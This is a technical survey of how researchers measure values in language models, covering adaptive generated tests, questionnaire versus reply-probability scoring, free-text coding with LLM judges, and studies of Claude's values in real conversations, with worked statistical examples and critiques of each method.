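If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time when c is 2, but 62% of the time when c is 0.5. In GETA, success means giving a reply that conforms to an accepted standard, for example by avoiding a social stereotype, so "ability" means how well the model conforms to that standard.

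An item is most useful when its outcome is uncertain. Its information is c² × p × (1 − p). When c is 2, this equals 1.00 if the item's difficulty matches the model's ability, and 0.07 if the model's ability is two units higher. The best new item therefore has a difficulty equal to the current estimate of the model's ability.

Jiang and colleagues collected 15,000 items on social bias, ethics and toxicity from 12 existing datasets. They used models' answers to these items to train networks that estimate the models' abilities and the items' difficulties, and they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write items of a requested difficulty. The test runs for ten rounds. In each round, the generator writes items whose difficulty should be close to each model's estimated ability, and all the models answer them. The system then works out how difficult the items actually were. It uses the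 ten items closest to the target difficulty to update the model's estimate, and it trains the generator further on items that were far from the target. A model's final score is based on about 150 items.

In one published run on virtues and vices, the estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 1.51, and the next example item had a difficulty of 1.28. The estimate fell to 1.41 after that round and to 0.81 after another, which included an item about a masked man who did not care whom he killed. The item asked which virtue or vice this showed, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "malevolent" once and "vice" three times. Other items contributed to the fall, but this one looks more like a vocabulary question than a test of values.

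To validate GETA, Jiang and colleagues compared eight models' scores with their results on public safety leaderboards, on unseen items of the same kind, and on items from unfamiliar sources. They rescaled the correlations to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no correlation if they used the usual conversion. On social bias, GETA's agreement with the leaderboards was 0.95, compared with 0.30 for a fixed test and 0.41 for an adaptive test that only selects existing items.

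The team's own breakdown shows that most of the benefit came from the statistical method for estimating abilities and difficulties, not from the generated items. The full system averaged 0.875 across the three comparisons, and the average dropped to 0.488 with a simpler estimation method. With a fixed pool of items in place of the generator, the system still averaged 0.859, and it did better than the full system on items from unfamiliar sources (0.834 against 0.793). The tests covered only eight models, all now superseded, and with so few models the 0.016 difference between the two averages could easily be chance.

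The idea of ability also suits some values better than others. Researchers can reasonably call one toxic prompt harder to handle well than another, but a model that ranks freedom above security has not failed a difficult item. A test of priorities therefore needs a different interpretation of a and b.

Adaptive testing also makes raw scores useless for comparison, because when the generator matches item difficulty to each model well, every model succeeds about half the time. Scores are comparable only if all the difficulties are on one scale. Within a run, GETA puts them on one scale by having every model answer the new items. A later run with new models and new items has no overlap with the first. Examiners commonly link two editions of a test with anchor items, which appear in both. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one. If the units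 are the same size, the researcher adds 0.5 to every new score before comparing it with an old one. The anchors have to stay secret, because a developer who trained a model on them would make them look easier and distort the adjustment.

Published GETA scores also don't show how far apart the best and worst models are, because Jiang and colleagues rescaled them so that the best of the eight models gets 1 and the worst gets 0 on each value.

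### Searching for questions that divide models

*Value Compass Benchmarks*, an online platform by Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), adapts GETA's generator to a different purpose. It covers 33 models and 27 dimensions, including the ten basic human values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and self-direction. The generator looks for items x that maximise

(1 − α) × D(x) + α × I(x)

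where D(x) is how far apart the models' replies are in the values they express, I(x) is how strongly the replies express values at all, and α sets the balance. The second term excludes neutral questions, such as ones about chemistry. When a developer releases a new model, the platform can run the search again.

Yao and colleagues compared a fixed test with their generated items on four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro. The fixed test gave the four nearly identical profiles, while the generated items separated them clearly. The researchers take this as evidence that the fixed test misses real differences. But the search rewards items that separate models, so some separation was bound to appear. In a study, 15 users found the platform informative and easy to use, but this doesn't show that its scores are accurate.

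*AdAEM*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, takes the same idea further. It starts from 1,535 general questions and makes more attempts with those that have produced the best results so far, while still trying neglected ones. Language models turn the chosen question into a more specific one, such as whether German-style limits on campaign finance would curb the political influence of private wealth. Cheaper models answer each draft so that the system can estimate how well the question divides them, and a model keeps revising the draft as long as the estimate rises by enough. Stronger models provide the final rating. The search produced 12,310 questions that touch on 106 countries.

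In the test, each of 16 models gives a position and three supporting points, and GPT-4o labels the Schwartz values in them. A model that expresses a value on a question counts as beating those that do not, and a rating system like the one used in chess turns these results into scores. A score of 99 on stimulation therefore means that a model almost always outranks the others on that value, not that 99% of its answers favour excitement.

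In a small human check, two graduate students rated 50 pairs of original and generated questions on a three-point scale. The generated questions scored higher on controversy (2.47 against 1.88) and slightly higher on reasonableness (2.85 against 2.67). In another check, the team instructed OpenAI's o3-mini to express a particular value. Its average score on that value rose from 76 to 99, and its scores on opposing values fell from 76 to 41. The scores therefore respond to a large, deliberate change, but this check does not show how much models differ without such an instruction.

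It is reasonable to build a test that looks for disagreement between models, because existing tests already cover the values that well-trained models share, and people choosing between models need to know where the models differ. But readers will be misled if they take the size of the differences as typical.

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions that each set freedom against safety. They agree on 900 and choose freedom on half of those. They disagree on the other 100, where model A chooses freedom on 70 and model B on 30. Across all 1,000 questions, model A chooses freedom 4 percentage points more often than model B. If a researcher keeps only the 100 questions on which they disagree, the gap grows to 40 points.

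| Questions scored | A chooses freedom | B chooses freedom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| The 100 that divide the models | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

The disagreements in this example are real and would reappear if the researcher asked again. But selecting questions on which the models disagree can also pick up chance differences. Suppose A chose freedom at random 55% of the time and B 45%, whatever the question. On the questions where they happened to differ, A would have chosen freedom about 60% of the time and B about 40%. If the researcher asked those questions again, the gap would shrink from about 20 points back to 10.

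Collecting fresh answers after selection therefore removes the part that is due to luck. To address the rest, researchers need to publish results on a random sample of questions alongside results on the selected ones. They can also use one group of models to choose the questions and then test a different group. AdAEM did not fully separate the two groups, because GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral Large, GLM-4 and Llama 3.3 70B helped select the questions and also appear in the results.

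### Deriving the values from model text

All these generators write items for categories that people chose. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the categories from what models write. It starts from an old idea in psychology, that language has words for the differences between people that matter most. Psychologists have long applied this idea by collecting descriptive words from dictionaries, having people rate themselves on each, and looking for groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together.

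Ye, Zhang and colleagues automate this procedure. One model extracts short value-laden statements from a large collection of model output, and a second model, Kaleido, labels the value behind each. When two labels mean nearly the same thing, the system keeps the more frequent one. The team then scores 693 test subjects on every remaining value, using a tool from *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) that measures values from free text. The subjects are 33 models, each under 21 prompts that steer it towards certain values. Using principal component analysis, which finds scores that vary together, the team groups the values into five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

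The parts of the system have some support. In earlier work, three annotators all approved 91% of the values that Kaleido named, and the scoring model matched psychologists' judgments about 90% of the time. To test the whole system, the team compared its five factors with Schwartz's ten values on how well each set fits new measurements, how well it predicts which of two models is safer on an established safety test, and how useful it is for steering a model towards human preferences. They report that the five factors did better.

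Schwartz developed his values for people, so a system fitted to model text has an advantage when the two are compared on models. One of the text collections, BeaverTails, comes from safety research, which may help explain why the factors predict safety. Much of the variety among the 693 subjects also comes from prompts, as in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, so the factors may partly describe values assigned by the prompts.

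An earlier attempt to derive values from model output, which Value Compass Benchmarks includes as one of its four systems, found three main dimensions instead of five. Ye, Zhang and colleagues criticise how that study collected its words and calculated its correlations. Even so, the disagreement suggests that the categories depend on the method as well as on the models. A stronger test would repeat the analysis on unprompted models with new text and check whether the same five factors appear.

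### The item writer's influence

When a language model writes test items, its own values and style can affect which conflicts it selects, how each option sounds and which details make one option seem sensible. For instance, a question about "protecting citizens" from a risky technology makes caution attractive. AdAEM's formal objective is meant to separate the values in a question from those in the answer, but it relies on language models to recognise both.

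The risk grows when the same model writes the questions and judges the replies, as GPT-4o does in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026). It judged ten models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol from the same developer. On a standard values questionnaire, its scores correlated at 0.874 on average with the models' self-ratings. This supports the scoring, but it cannot show whether GPT-4o chose a fair range of value conflicts.

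In the advice study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, Gemini 3 wrote the scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash sorted the replies, and both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were among the models tested. The design limits the bias this overlap could cause, because people decided which action was better and Gemini 3 Flash only identified which of two actions a reply recommended. Its classifications matched the researchers' in all 100 replies they checked. A Gemini model might still be more likely than other models to interpret scenarios written by Gemini 3 as intended, and human checks on individual items would not detect that.

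GETA's results show how hard it is to recognise such an advantage. Its generator belonged to Meta's Llama family, and the small Llama 2 model ranked last of eight on the fixed test of social bias but first on GETA's. It also rose from second-last to first on toxicity. An advantage for models related to the generator would produce a pattern like this. But the same model ranked last on ethics under both methods, and an outside leaderboard also rated it less biased than its larger version, so GETA's bias ranking may be more accurate than the fixed test's.

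Jiang and colleagues also swapped the generator for other models and varied other settings, and report that the scores stayed about as valid across 12 configurations. This is useful evidence that the results don't depend on one generator, although the overall correlation could stay stable even if a generator boosted the scores of one model family. AdAEM spreads this risk by drawing its questions from several developers' models.

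To test directly whether a generator's items favour models from its own family, researchers could have generators from two families write items for the same values and give every item to models from both. Suppose Gemini models average 80 on Gemini's items and 74 on GPT's, while GPT models average 70 on Gemini's items and 68 on GPT's. Gemini's items are easier for both families by at least 2 points, so the Gemini models' 6-point gap overstates any favouritism. The 4-point difference between the two families' gaps is the part that depends on pairing a model with items from its own family. Either generator's items could be causing this effect, and items from a third family would help to tell which.

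## Can realistic queries with pre-rated replies stand in for questionnaire items?

Every test item needs a label for the value it measures, and the label usually comes from a person or a model judging the text. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 20 items from each of two labelled collections, ValueNet and FULCRA. For each item, 40 people said whether they would act or reply that way, and they also filled in a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. If an item labelled "universalism" measures universalism, people who score high on that value should endorse the item more than others do. Only one ValueNet item and two FULCRA items showed this pattern for their labelled values. The samples were small, but the result suggests that reading a text is a poor way to tell which values lead people to agree with it.

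### Labelling replies by who agrees with them

Han and colleagues therefore derived each reply's label from data on who agrees with it. They started with about 1.1 million real messages from two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum on personal conflicts, and the American advice column Dear Abby. Automatic filters and a manual review cut these to 104 queries, 26 from each source.

GPT-4o then wrote five replies to each query, with instructions to take different, even polarising, positions in 25 to 50 words. The team had first asked it for replies that expressed a chosen value, but only 9 of 80 appealed to people who held that value.

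Next, 681 people rated the replies, with about 46 ratings per reply. They answered "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?" on a six-point scale, then completed a 21-item values questionnaire (PVQ-21) and a ten-item Big Five test. For each reply and each value, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between people's ratings and their questionnaire scores. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. A reply serves as an item for a value if the correlation is at least 0.30 and statistically significant.

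In one query, a user asks what to do about feeling lonely. One of the five replies suggests contacting family, old friends or colleagues, since reviving an old relationship can be more fulfilling than seeking a new one. This reply had correlations of 0.49 with achievement, 0.37 with power, 0.29 with hedonism, −0.34 with benevolence and −0.40 with tradition. It therefore counts as an item for achievement and power, although many readers would have guessed benevolence.

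Some of these tags are probably due to chance. With 46 raters, a correlation of 0.30 or more turns up by chance about 2% of the time. Comparing 520 replies with ten values gives 5,200 correlations, so chance alone would produce about 110 tags even if no reply were related to any value. The dataset has 286. The achievement tag in the example is unlikely to be due to chance because its correlation is so strong, but tags near the threshold are less certain.

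To score a model, Han and colleagues asked it the same question about each reply six times, using three prompt wordings with the answer options in both orders. Suppose a model rates the loneliness reply 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 and 3, for an average of 4.0. That average is then averaged with those for the other achievement replies. If the result is 3.6 and the average of all the model's ratings is 3.9, its achievement score is 3.6 − 3.9 = −0.3. Subtracting the overall average corrects for a model's tendency to rate everything high or low.

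The team tested 44 models in early 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. Most scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction, and lowest on power, achievement and tradition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 0.65 on benevolence and −0.65 on tradition, and its benevolence score rose to 0.95 when it reasoned before answering.

Han and colleagues report high reliability, with Cronbach's alpha between 0.76 and 0.96 for the ten values. But they calculated alpha from differences between models, and some models rate everything higher than others. On the personality replies, one Mistral model's average ratings were around 2 and a GPT-4o version's were close to 4. If alpha includes such differences, any set of replies will look consistent, whether or not the replies express the same value.

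### Scoring replies by their probability

Value Portrait uses realistic queries, but a model that rates a displayed reply is still giving a self-report. In a study from the same laboratory, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) removed the rating. They gave the model only the query, with an instruction to respond naturally, and calculated its probability of giving each of the five prepared replies.

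The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates one by one. This is a minuscule number, so the researchers add the logarithms instead. The logarithm is 0 for a certain token and increasingly negative for less likely ones. For a value c, the score is

score(c) = (1/|S(c)|) × Σₛ [(1/|R(c,s)|) × Σᵣ log P(r | s)]

where S(c) is the set of scenarios with at least one reply tagged c, R(c,s) is the set of those replies in scenario s, and log P(r | s) is the summed log-probability of reply r. Averaging within each scenario first prevents a scenario with several tagged replies from counting several times. The researchers then rank the ten values by score.

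An invented example with two scenarios shows the calculation.

| Scenario | Value tag | Tokens | Summed log-probability | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security | 40 | −60 | −1.50 |
| 1 | Security | 50 | −80 | −1.60 |
| 1 | Stimulation | 25 | −50 | −2.00 |
| 2 | Security | 40 | −50 | −1.25 |
| 2 | Stimulation | 30 | −60 | −2.00 |

The two security replies in scenario 1 average −70, and the one in scenario 2 has −50, so security scores −60. Stimulation ranks higher with −55, the average of −50 and −60. Dividing each reply's sum by its number of tokens reverses the ranking, with security at −1.40 and stimulation at −2.00. The security replies were more predictable per token but ranked lower on the sums because they were longer.

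Length could matter as much in the real data. Scores for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 ranged from −161.8 for benevolence to −204.9 for hedonism. Length alone would produce that gap if the hedonism replies were 27% longer and equally predictable per token. Song and colleagues kept the sum as their main score because it measures the probability of the complete reply, and used the per-token average as a check.

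The scores also depend on which scenarios a value appears in. Self-direction has tagged replies in 9 scenarios and power in 45. A value will rank low if all five prepared replies in its scenarios happen to be improbable. Subtracting each scenario's average from its replies would remove this effect, but the published formula doesn't do this.

### How far the two profiles agree

Song and colleagues tested eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families, ranging from 4 to 235 billion parameters. They gave each model PVQ-21 and a related 40-item questionnaire, PVQ-40, and compared the resulting rankings of the ten values with the ranking from reply probabilities.

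| Comparison | Average rank correlation, summed scores | Average rank correlation, per-token scores |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 with PVQ-21 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Reply probabilities with PVQ-40 | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Reply probabilities with PVQ-21 | 0.28 | −0.16 |

All eight models showed the gap, but its size varied. The correlation between reply probabilities and PVQ-40 scores was 0.72 for the larger Qwen 2.5 model and −0.08 for the smaller Qwen 3 model. For the Big Five, two questionnaires correlated at 0.77 with each other but at only 0.26 and 0.11 with reply probabilities.

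The per-token results show that the length penalty doesn't explain the disagreement. They also show that the new profile depends heavily on the scoring rule, since the modest agreement on values disappears when the rule changes.

Both methods rank benevolence high. Under summed scoring, it had the most probable replies in seven models and came second in the eighth, and it was among the top three values on PVQ-40 in every model. The rankings differ mostly in the order of the other values.

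A model that agreed with one PVQ-40 item about a value such as security tended to agree with the others, but the probability it gave one reply about that value did not predict the probabilities it gave the rest. The value an item belonged to explained 53% of the variation in a model's PVQ-40 answers, compared with 23% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For reply probabilities, the value explained about 4%, the same as with shuffled labels.

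The researchers also told seven of the models to adopt personas, such as an elderly or a right-wing person, and compared the changes in the models' values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. On a scale from −1 to 1, similarity to the survey differences averaged 0.60 for the changes in PVQ-40 answers and −0.03 for the changes in reply probabilities. This counts against treating persona experiments such as the one by Serapio-García and colleagues as evidence about ordinary replies, although the personalities assigned in that experiment did carry over into social media posts.

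### Can models tell what an item measures?

Song and colleagues suggest that models answer questionnaires consistently because it is obvious which trait each item measures. When an item mentions "a forgiving nature", a model can identify the trait as agreeableness and give the answer that its training favours, even if it doesn't behave that way elsewhere.

To test this, they showed seven of the models each item with a definition of each value or trait and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a match or reports a false one. The average score was between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires but only 0.09 on the Value Portrait replies.

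A low score on the replies is good if the aim is to stop models from guessing the purpose of the test, but it could also mean that the tags have little to do with what the replies say. For example, it would be hard to identify achievement from advice to ring an old friend. The researchers also used a slightly stricter prompt for the replies, asking what the item "primarily" measured.

In a second, more direct test, the team rewrote all 84 items across PVQ-40 and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire to make it less obvious what each one measured. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the Big Five questionnaire, the share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. On PVQ-40 it fell from 53% to 43%, with a drop in only five of the eight, so the evidence for values is weaker.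 Agreement with reply probabilities rose from 0.31 to 0.42 for values and from 0.26 to 0.46 for traits.

This is the study's best evidence that recognisable wording inflates consistency, but the rewriting also made the items narrower. A general statement about valuing safety became one about double-checking the locks before bed, which covers only a small part of security and is an odd thing to ask a chatbot. People too might answer such items less consistently, but the researchers checked only whether machines could still identify the target.

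Further support comes from four models, each tested before and after instruction training. The training raised the share of variation explained by the value from 42% to 61% on the original PVQ-40 items, but left it at 45% on the rewritten ones. The pattern held in all four models, though four is too few for a firm statistical conclusion. It fits the idea that training teaches models how to answer when they can see which value is being tested.

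### Does the gap come from the models or from the measure?

Low agreement between the methods would mean little if the replies were unrelated to questionnaire values. Song and colleagues tested for a relationship using the 559 raters whose questionnaire answers and reply ratings they could link. They divided the raters into five groups, assigned tags to the replies using four groups, and tested the tags on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. Raters in the held-out group gave higher ratings to replies whose tags matched their own questionnaire profiles.

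The effect was statistically clear but tiny, with a partial correlation of 0.06 for values and 0.03 for traits. A single rating is a weak measure of a person's values, so small effects are expected and averages should do better. When the researchers averaged ratings from people whose data had not been used to set the tags, the value tag explained 8.4% of the variation between items, compared with the 2.3% expected if there were no structure. It explained 2.2% of the variation in the models' probabilities. The human result for Big Five traits was not significant, so this check supports only the value tags.

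The replies can therefore carry some information about values, at least when people rate them. It is less certain that their probabilities do. If replies with the same tag don't rise and fall together, their average is likely to be noisy, which limits how strongly the resulting ranking can correlate with any other measure. The figure of 0.31 may partly reflect an unreliable measure rather than a gap between what models report and how they behave. Researchers could test this by splitting the replies for each value into two halves, making a profile from each half and correlating the two profiles.

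Instruction training changed the reply-probability profile in similar ways across the four pairs (average similarity 0.78 on the scale from −1 to 1), which suggests that the profiles aren't pure noise. But every model received the same fixed replies, so the shared pattern could also come from the replies' length or style. The changes in the profiles didn't match the changes in questionnaire answers (similarity −0.10).

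There is also no human figure to compare with 0.31. Most raters saw only eight scenarios, too few to rank one person's ten values from that person's reactions, so we don't know how well such a ranking would match the person's questionnaire. As *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out, broad personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly even in people. The disagreement does not depend on this dataset, though, since Contreras found a similar gap with freely written replies.

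### The trouble with replies the model did not write

The models did not write the replies in this test and might never write anything like them. Song and colleagues answer that fixed replies have tags based on human data, whereas coding free text for values is error-prone. They describe their score as between a questionnaire and free generation.

They also tested whether the prepared replies were plausible for each model. For every query, they sampled ten replies from the model and ranked them together with the five prepared ones by summed log-probability. Across the eight models, the highest-ranked prepared reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15, which the researchers take as evidence that the prepared replies are within the models' normal range.

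Models varied widely around this average. The best prepared reply had a median rank of 1 for both GPT-OSS models, the smaller Qwen 2.5 model and the smaller Qwen 3 model, but 11 for both Gemma models, which is the lowest possible rank for the best of five replies among 15. For at least half the queries, then, all ten of a Gemma model's own replies were more probable than any of the five prepared ones. High ranks are also hard to interpret, because the summed score favours short texts and the prepared replies have at most about 50 words. A short reply can outrank a model's usual long answer without resembling it. Song and colleagues accept that the ranks don't show how often a model would produce these replies.

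Who wrote and rated the replies matters too. GPT-4o wrote them, and OpenAI's two open models are among the four that ranked them highest. The tags come from English-speaking raters with limited ethnic diversity. Even for those raters, a tag shows which people identify with a reply, while a model may assign the same reply a high probability because its wording is conventional. This is the problem of measurement invariance that Sühr and colleagues raised about questionnaires, and validating replies on people doesn't solve it.

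The method also requires token probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide. Developers could run it on their own systems, but outside researchers are mostly limited to open models. The method scores each reply as if it came straight after the query, although the GPT-OSS models normally reason first. Reasoning first raised benevolence scores in Han and colleagues' tests.

Song and colleagues say the next step is to analyse open-ended replies. The reply-probability profiles still lack evidence of criterion validity. They would gain some if models whose probabilities favour security also wrote more security-minded answers to the same 104 queries.

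## How are values read from what a model writes freely?

Researchers let a model write freely and then code the text, or sort it into categories such as "supports the proposal" or "appeals to security". This shows what the model writes by itself, which scoring prepared replies does not, and tests it on a task that people often give models. However, the result depends on the coder, which is usually an LLM judge.

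### From a text to a score

Researchers first choose the prompts, which determine the situations that the result covers. They sample several texts per prompt because a chatbot's response usually varies. They also write a codebook, which defines each category and explains how to label borderline cases. For honesty, they might count a text that admits uncertainty but not one that merely contains the word "honest". People or an LLM judge then label every text. To check the labels, researchers have people independently label a sample and compare the results. They then turn the labels into a score, such as the share of texts that express honesty, averaged over many prompt templates.

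The check needs care when a category is rare. If only 5% of texts express honesty, a judge that never reports it agrees with people on 95% of texts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Both are 0.95 for the useless judge, so kappa is 0.

A coder can record a text's stance (for, neutral or against) or the values in its reasons. Two essays might both support a carbon tax, one because it protects future generations and the other because it raises money with little waste. A third might oppose the tax because it hurts poor households, which reflects the same concern for vulnerable people as the first essay.

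### Which side a model takes when it helps someone write

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measured stance in *IssueBench* with prompts taken from real use. They began with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of chatbot conversations and used keyword filters and GPT-4 to narrow these to 32,100 messages about political issues. They then grouped the messages by topic with a clustering program, reviewed the groups by hand, and kept 212 issues, from cryptocurrency regulation to the Yugoslav Wars.

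About 8,700 of the messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students turned these into 3,916 different templates by replacing the topic with a blank and deleting anything that favoured one side. They kept the original spelling mistakes. Each of the 212 issues has a neutral, a positive and a negative framing, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining these with the templates gives 2,490,576 prompts. The experiments used 1,000 of the templates and five replies per prompt, or about 3.2 million texts from each of eight models.

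The codebook has five stances, from "only pro" through "neutral" to "only con", and a separate label for refusals. "Mostly pro" means that a text favours the issue but briefly mentions a drawback. Two researchers labelled 500 texts and disagreed on 14. The team then tried 13 language models as judges, with eight prompts each, and chose Llama 3.1 70B. Its F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 0.77 and rose to 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as one category. The judge almost never confused support with opposition. The 0.77 may be slightly too high, because the team picked the best judge using the same 500 texts, and Llama 3.1 70B was also one of the eight models tested.

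With the neutral framing, each model took a single stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those its usual stance was positive or negative. It wrote against domestic violence and racism, as almost anyone would want. But it also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, which divides American opinion, while staying neutral on the ethics of abortion.

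The models mostly followed instructions to take a side. GPT-4o-mini's texts were usually positive on 167 issues when the prompt asked for a positive text, and usually negative on 197 when it asked for a negative one. The more positively the model wrote about an issue by default, the less often it produced a purely negative text on request. This resistance is useful because a default that persists against an instruction is stronger evidence about the model than one that any prompt can reverse.

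Röttger and colleagues also compared the models with American voters on 20 issues. They scored voters on each issue by subtracting the share who opposed it from the share who supported it, and scored the models' texts the same way. On average, the models were about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans, and they were closer to Democrats on 17 of the issues. The models clearly lean towards Democrats on these 20 issues, but the distances compare shares of people with shares of texts. A voter who mildly supports same-sex marriage counts once, while a model with the same mild view might write in favour every time and score close to 1. This could help explain why the models looked more extreme than either party on half the issues. The voters were also volunteers on a political website.

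The eight models were very similar, apart from the Chinese model Qwen 2.5, which wrote more favourably about China's political system. All eight date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced them.

### Finding the reasons

In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) looked for justifications that models repeatedly give for their stances. They gave the 62 Political Compass propositions to six open models in 420 prompt variations. Each variation paired one of 21 descriptions of a person, such as someone aged 65 or on the far right, with one of 20 instructions. This produced 156,240 responses, and they analysed about 70,000 of them as free text.

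For each proposition, the team separated supporting replies from opposing ones, then split them into sentences. An embedding model converted each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar lists. A clustering program grouped sentences whose lists were close, and the team discarded groups of fewer than ten sentences. The sentence nearest the middle of each group served as its summary. A language model then removed groups that contained no reason, such as variations on "I agree with the proposition". The remaining 584 groups are the "tropes" of the title. One trope is that a just society ensures equal opportunities for all.

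This method doesn't need a list of values in advance, but it finds only stock phrases. The filters removed 95% of the 570,000 sentences, and they would also drop an argument that a model worded differently each time. Wright and colleagues also warn that the clusters change with the program's settings.

Telling a model to answer as a far-left or far-right person often changed its multiple-choice answers greatly. Yet on social questions, far-left, mainstream and far-right personas all shared 32 tropes in their free text. Wright and colleagues conclude that comparing stances alone can hide similarities in the reasons. But the team clustered supporting and opposing replies separately, so two personas can share a trope on a proposition only if they sometimes took the same side of it. The overlap therefore doesn't show that opposite stances rest on the same values.

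Other researchers start with a list of values and score text against it. In Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), which Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) present in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, GPT-3.5 Turbo first splits a text into short value-laden statements that make sense without their context. One of the paper's examples is "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." A second model, ValueLlama, estimates whether each statement is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes that value. If the statement is relevant and takes a side, its score is

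w = P(support) − P(oppose)

Suppose ValueLlama gives the example a 0.90 probability of supporting universalism and a 0.02 probability of opposing it. The example's score is the difference, 0.88. If the only other relevant statement scores −0.40, the text's universalism score is the average of the two, 0.24. Opposition is scored separately because a text can discuss a value in order to reject it. Older programs that count words from a dictionary don't make this distinction. One linked a blog post about school to the value of power because the post contained the word "money".

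Ye, Zhang and colleagues also used ValueLlama to derive their five factors. It is about 90% accurate on single statements, but the evidence on whole texts is weaker. Ye, Xie and colleagues used GPV to score 791 blogs on four broad values, and its scores correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with a dictionary program's scores for the same values. They argue that the dictionary misreads texts, which is plausible, but correlations this close to zero can't support either method.

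They then applied GPV to text from 17 language models. Pairs of values that should go together in theory, such as individualism and self-direction, correlated at 0.57 on average, compared with 0.21 for questionnaires. They suggest this may be because ValueLlama learned during training how values are related. But that could also lead ValueLlama to find both values in text that expresses only one, in which case some of the correlation would be method variance that comes from the coder rather than the text.

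GPV scores also predicted the models' relative safety with 86% accuracy, compared with 57% for questionnaires. GPV had an advantage because it scored replies to prompts from the same safety collection that supplied the safety ratings. The result shows that GPV can usefully summarise behaviour in a particular setting, but predicting safety in a different setting would be a harder test.

### Labelling values in real conversations

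*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, used conversations that people had already held with the model. The researchers sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's reply needed judgment as well as facts. To protect privacy, they had Claude read the conversations and extract short labels without personal details.

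The study counts as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply. If a user complains that their job doesn't match what they were promised, and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". If Claude presents the mismatch as a chance to learn, it might be "professional growth". The coder could invent labels, which led to 3,307 values. The team sorted these into five broad groups: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal.

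The most common labels were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). These mostly describe good service, so they are weak evidence of how Claude would settle a moral conflict. The labels also varied with the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice. In 3.0% of conversations Claude strongly resisted the user's values, typically when a request was likely to break Anthropic's rules. Those cases are better evidence of its priorities, because Claude couldn't just go along with the user.

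Human reviewers judged that the extracted values represented the conversation accurately 98.8% of the time. This is strong evidence that the coder rarely invented values, but the reviewers were approving labels it had already supplied, which is a weak check for values it missed. The study is least informative about rare values. Three-quarters of the values appeared in under 0.04% of conversations, or fewer than about 125. If the coder wrongly reported one of these values in just one conversation in 1,000, it would produce about 300 false cases, which would outnumber the true ones.

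Thousands of labels are too many for comparing models, so in July 2026 the company published a more compact version, *Claude's values across models and languages*. The team merged the 3,307 values into 339. Claude then marked each one as present or absent in 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three Claude models and 20 languages. The team used a statistical method to find which values tend to occur together and to place each conversation on four scales, which run from deference to caution, from warmth to rigour, from depth to brevity, and from candour to execution. The analysis adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.

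On the scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations from the average towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If positions on the scale follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. Anthropic describes these differences as small relative to the variation across conversations, and the four scales together account for only 15% of the variation in expressed values. The results match users' and employees' impressions, such as complaints that Opus 4.7 hedges more than the other models. This is some evidence that the scales measure something real, though the impressions are informal and some come from Anthropic's own employees.

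### When the coder makes more mistakes on one model

All these studies compare models or settings, so it matters whether the coder errs equally often on each. In an invented example, models A and B both express benevolence in 20% of their texts. The coder detects 85% of these texts for both models. It also wrongly reports benevolence in 10% of A's other texts and 20% of B's, perhaps because it mistakes B's friendly tone for benevolence.

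| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of texts | 20% | 20% |
| True cases the judge catches | 17% | 17% |
| False alarms, as a share of all texts | 8% | 16% |
| Share the judge reports | 25% | 33% |
| Correction from human labels | −5 points | −13 points |
| Corrected share | 20% | 20% |

The judge's labels show a gap of 8 points when the true gap is zero. Having it label more texts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

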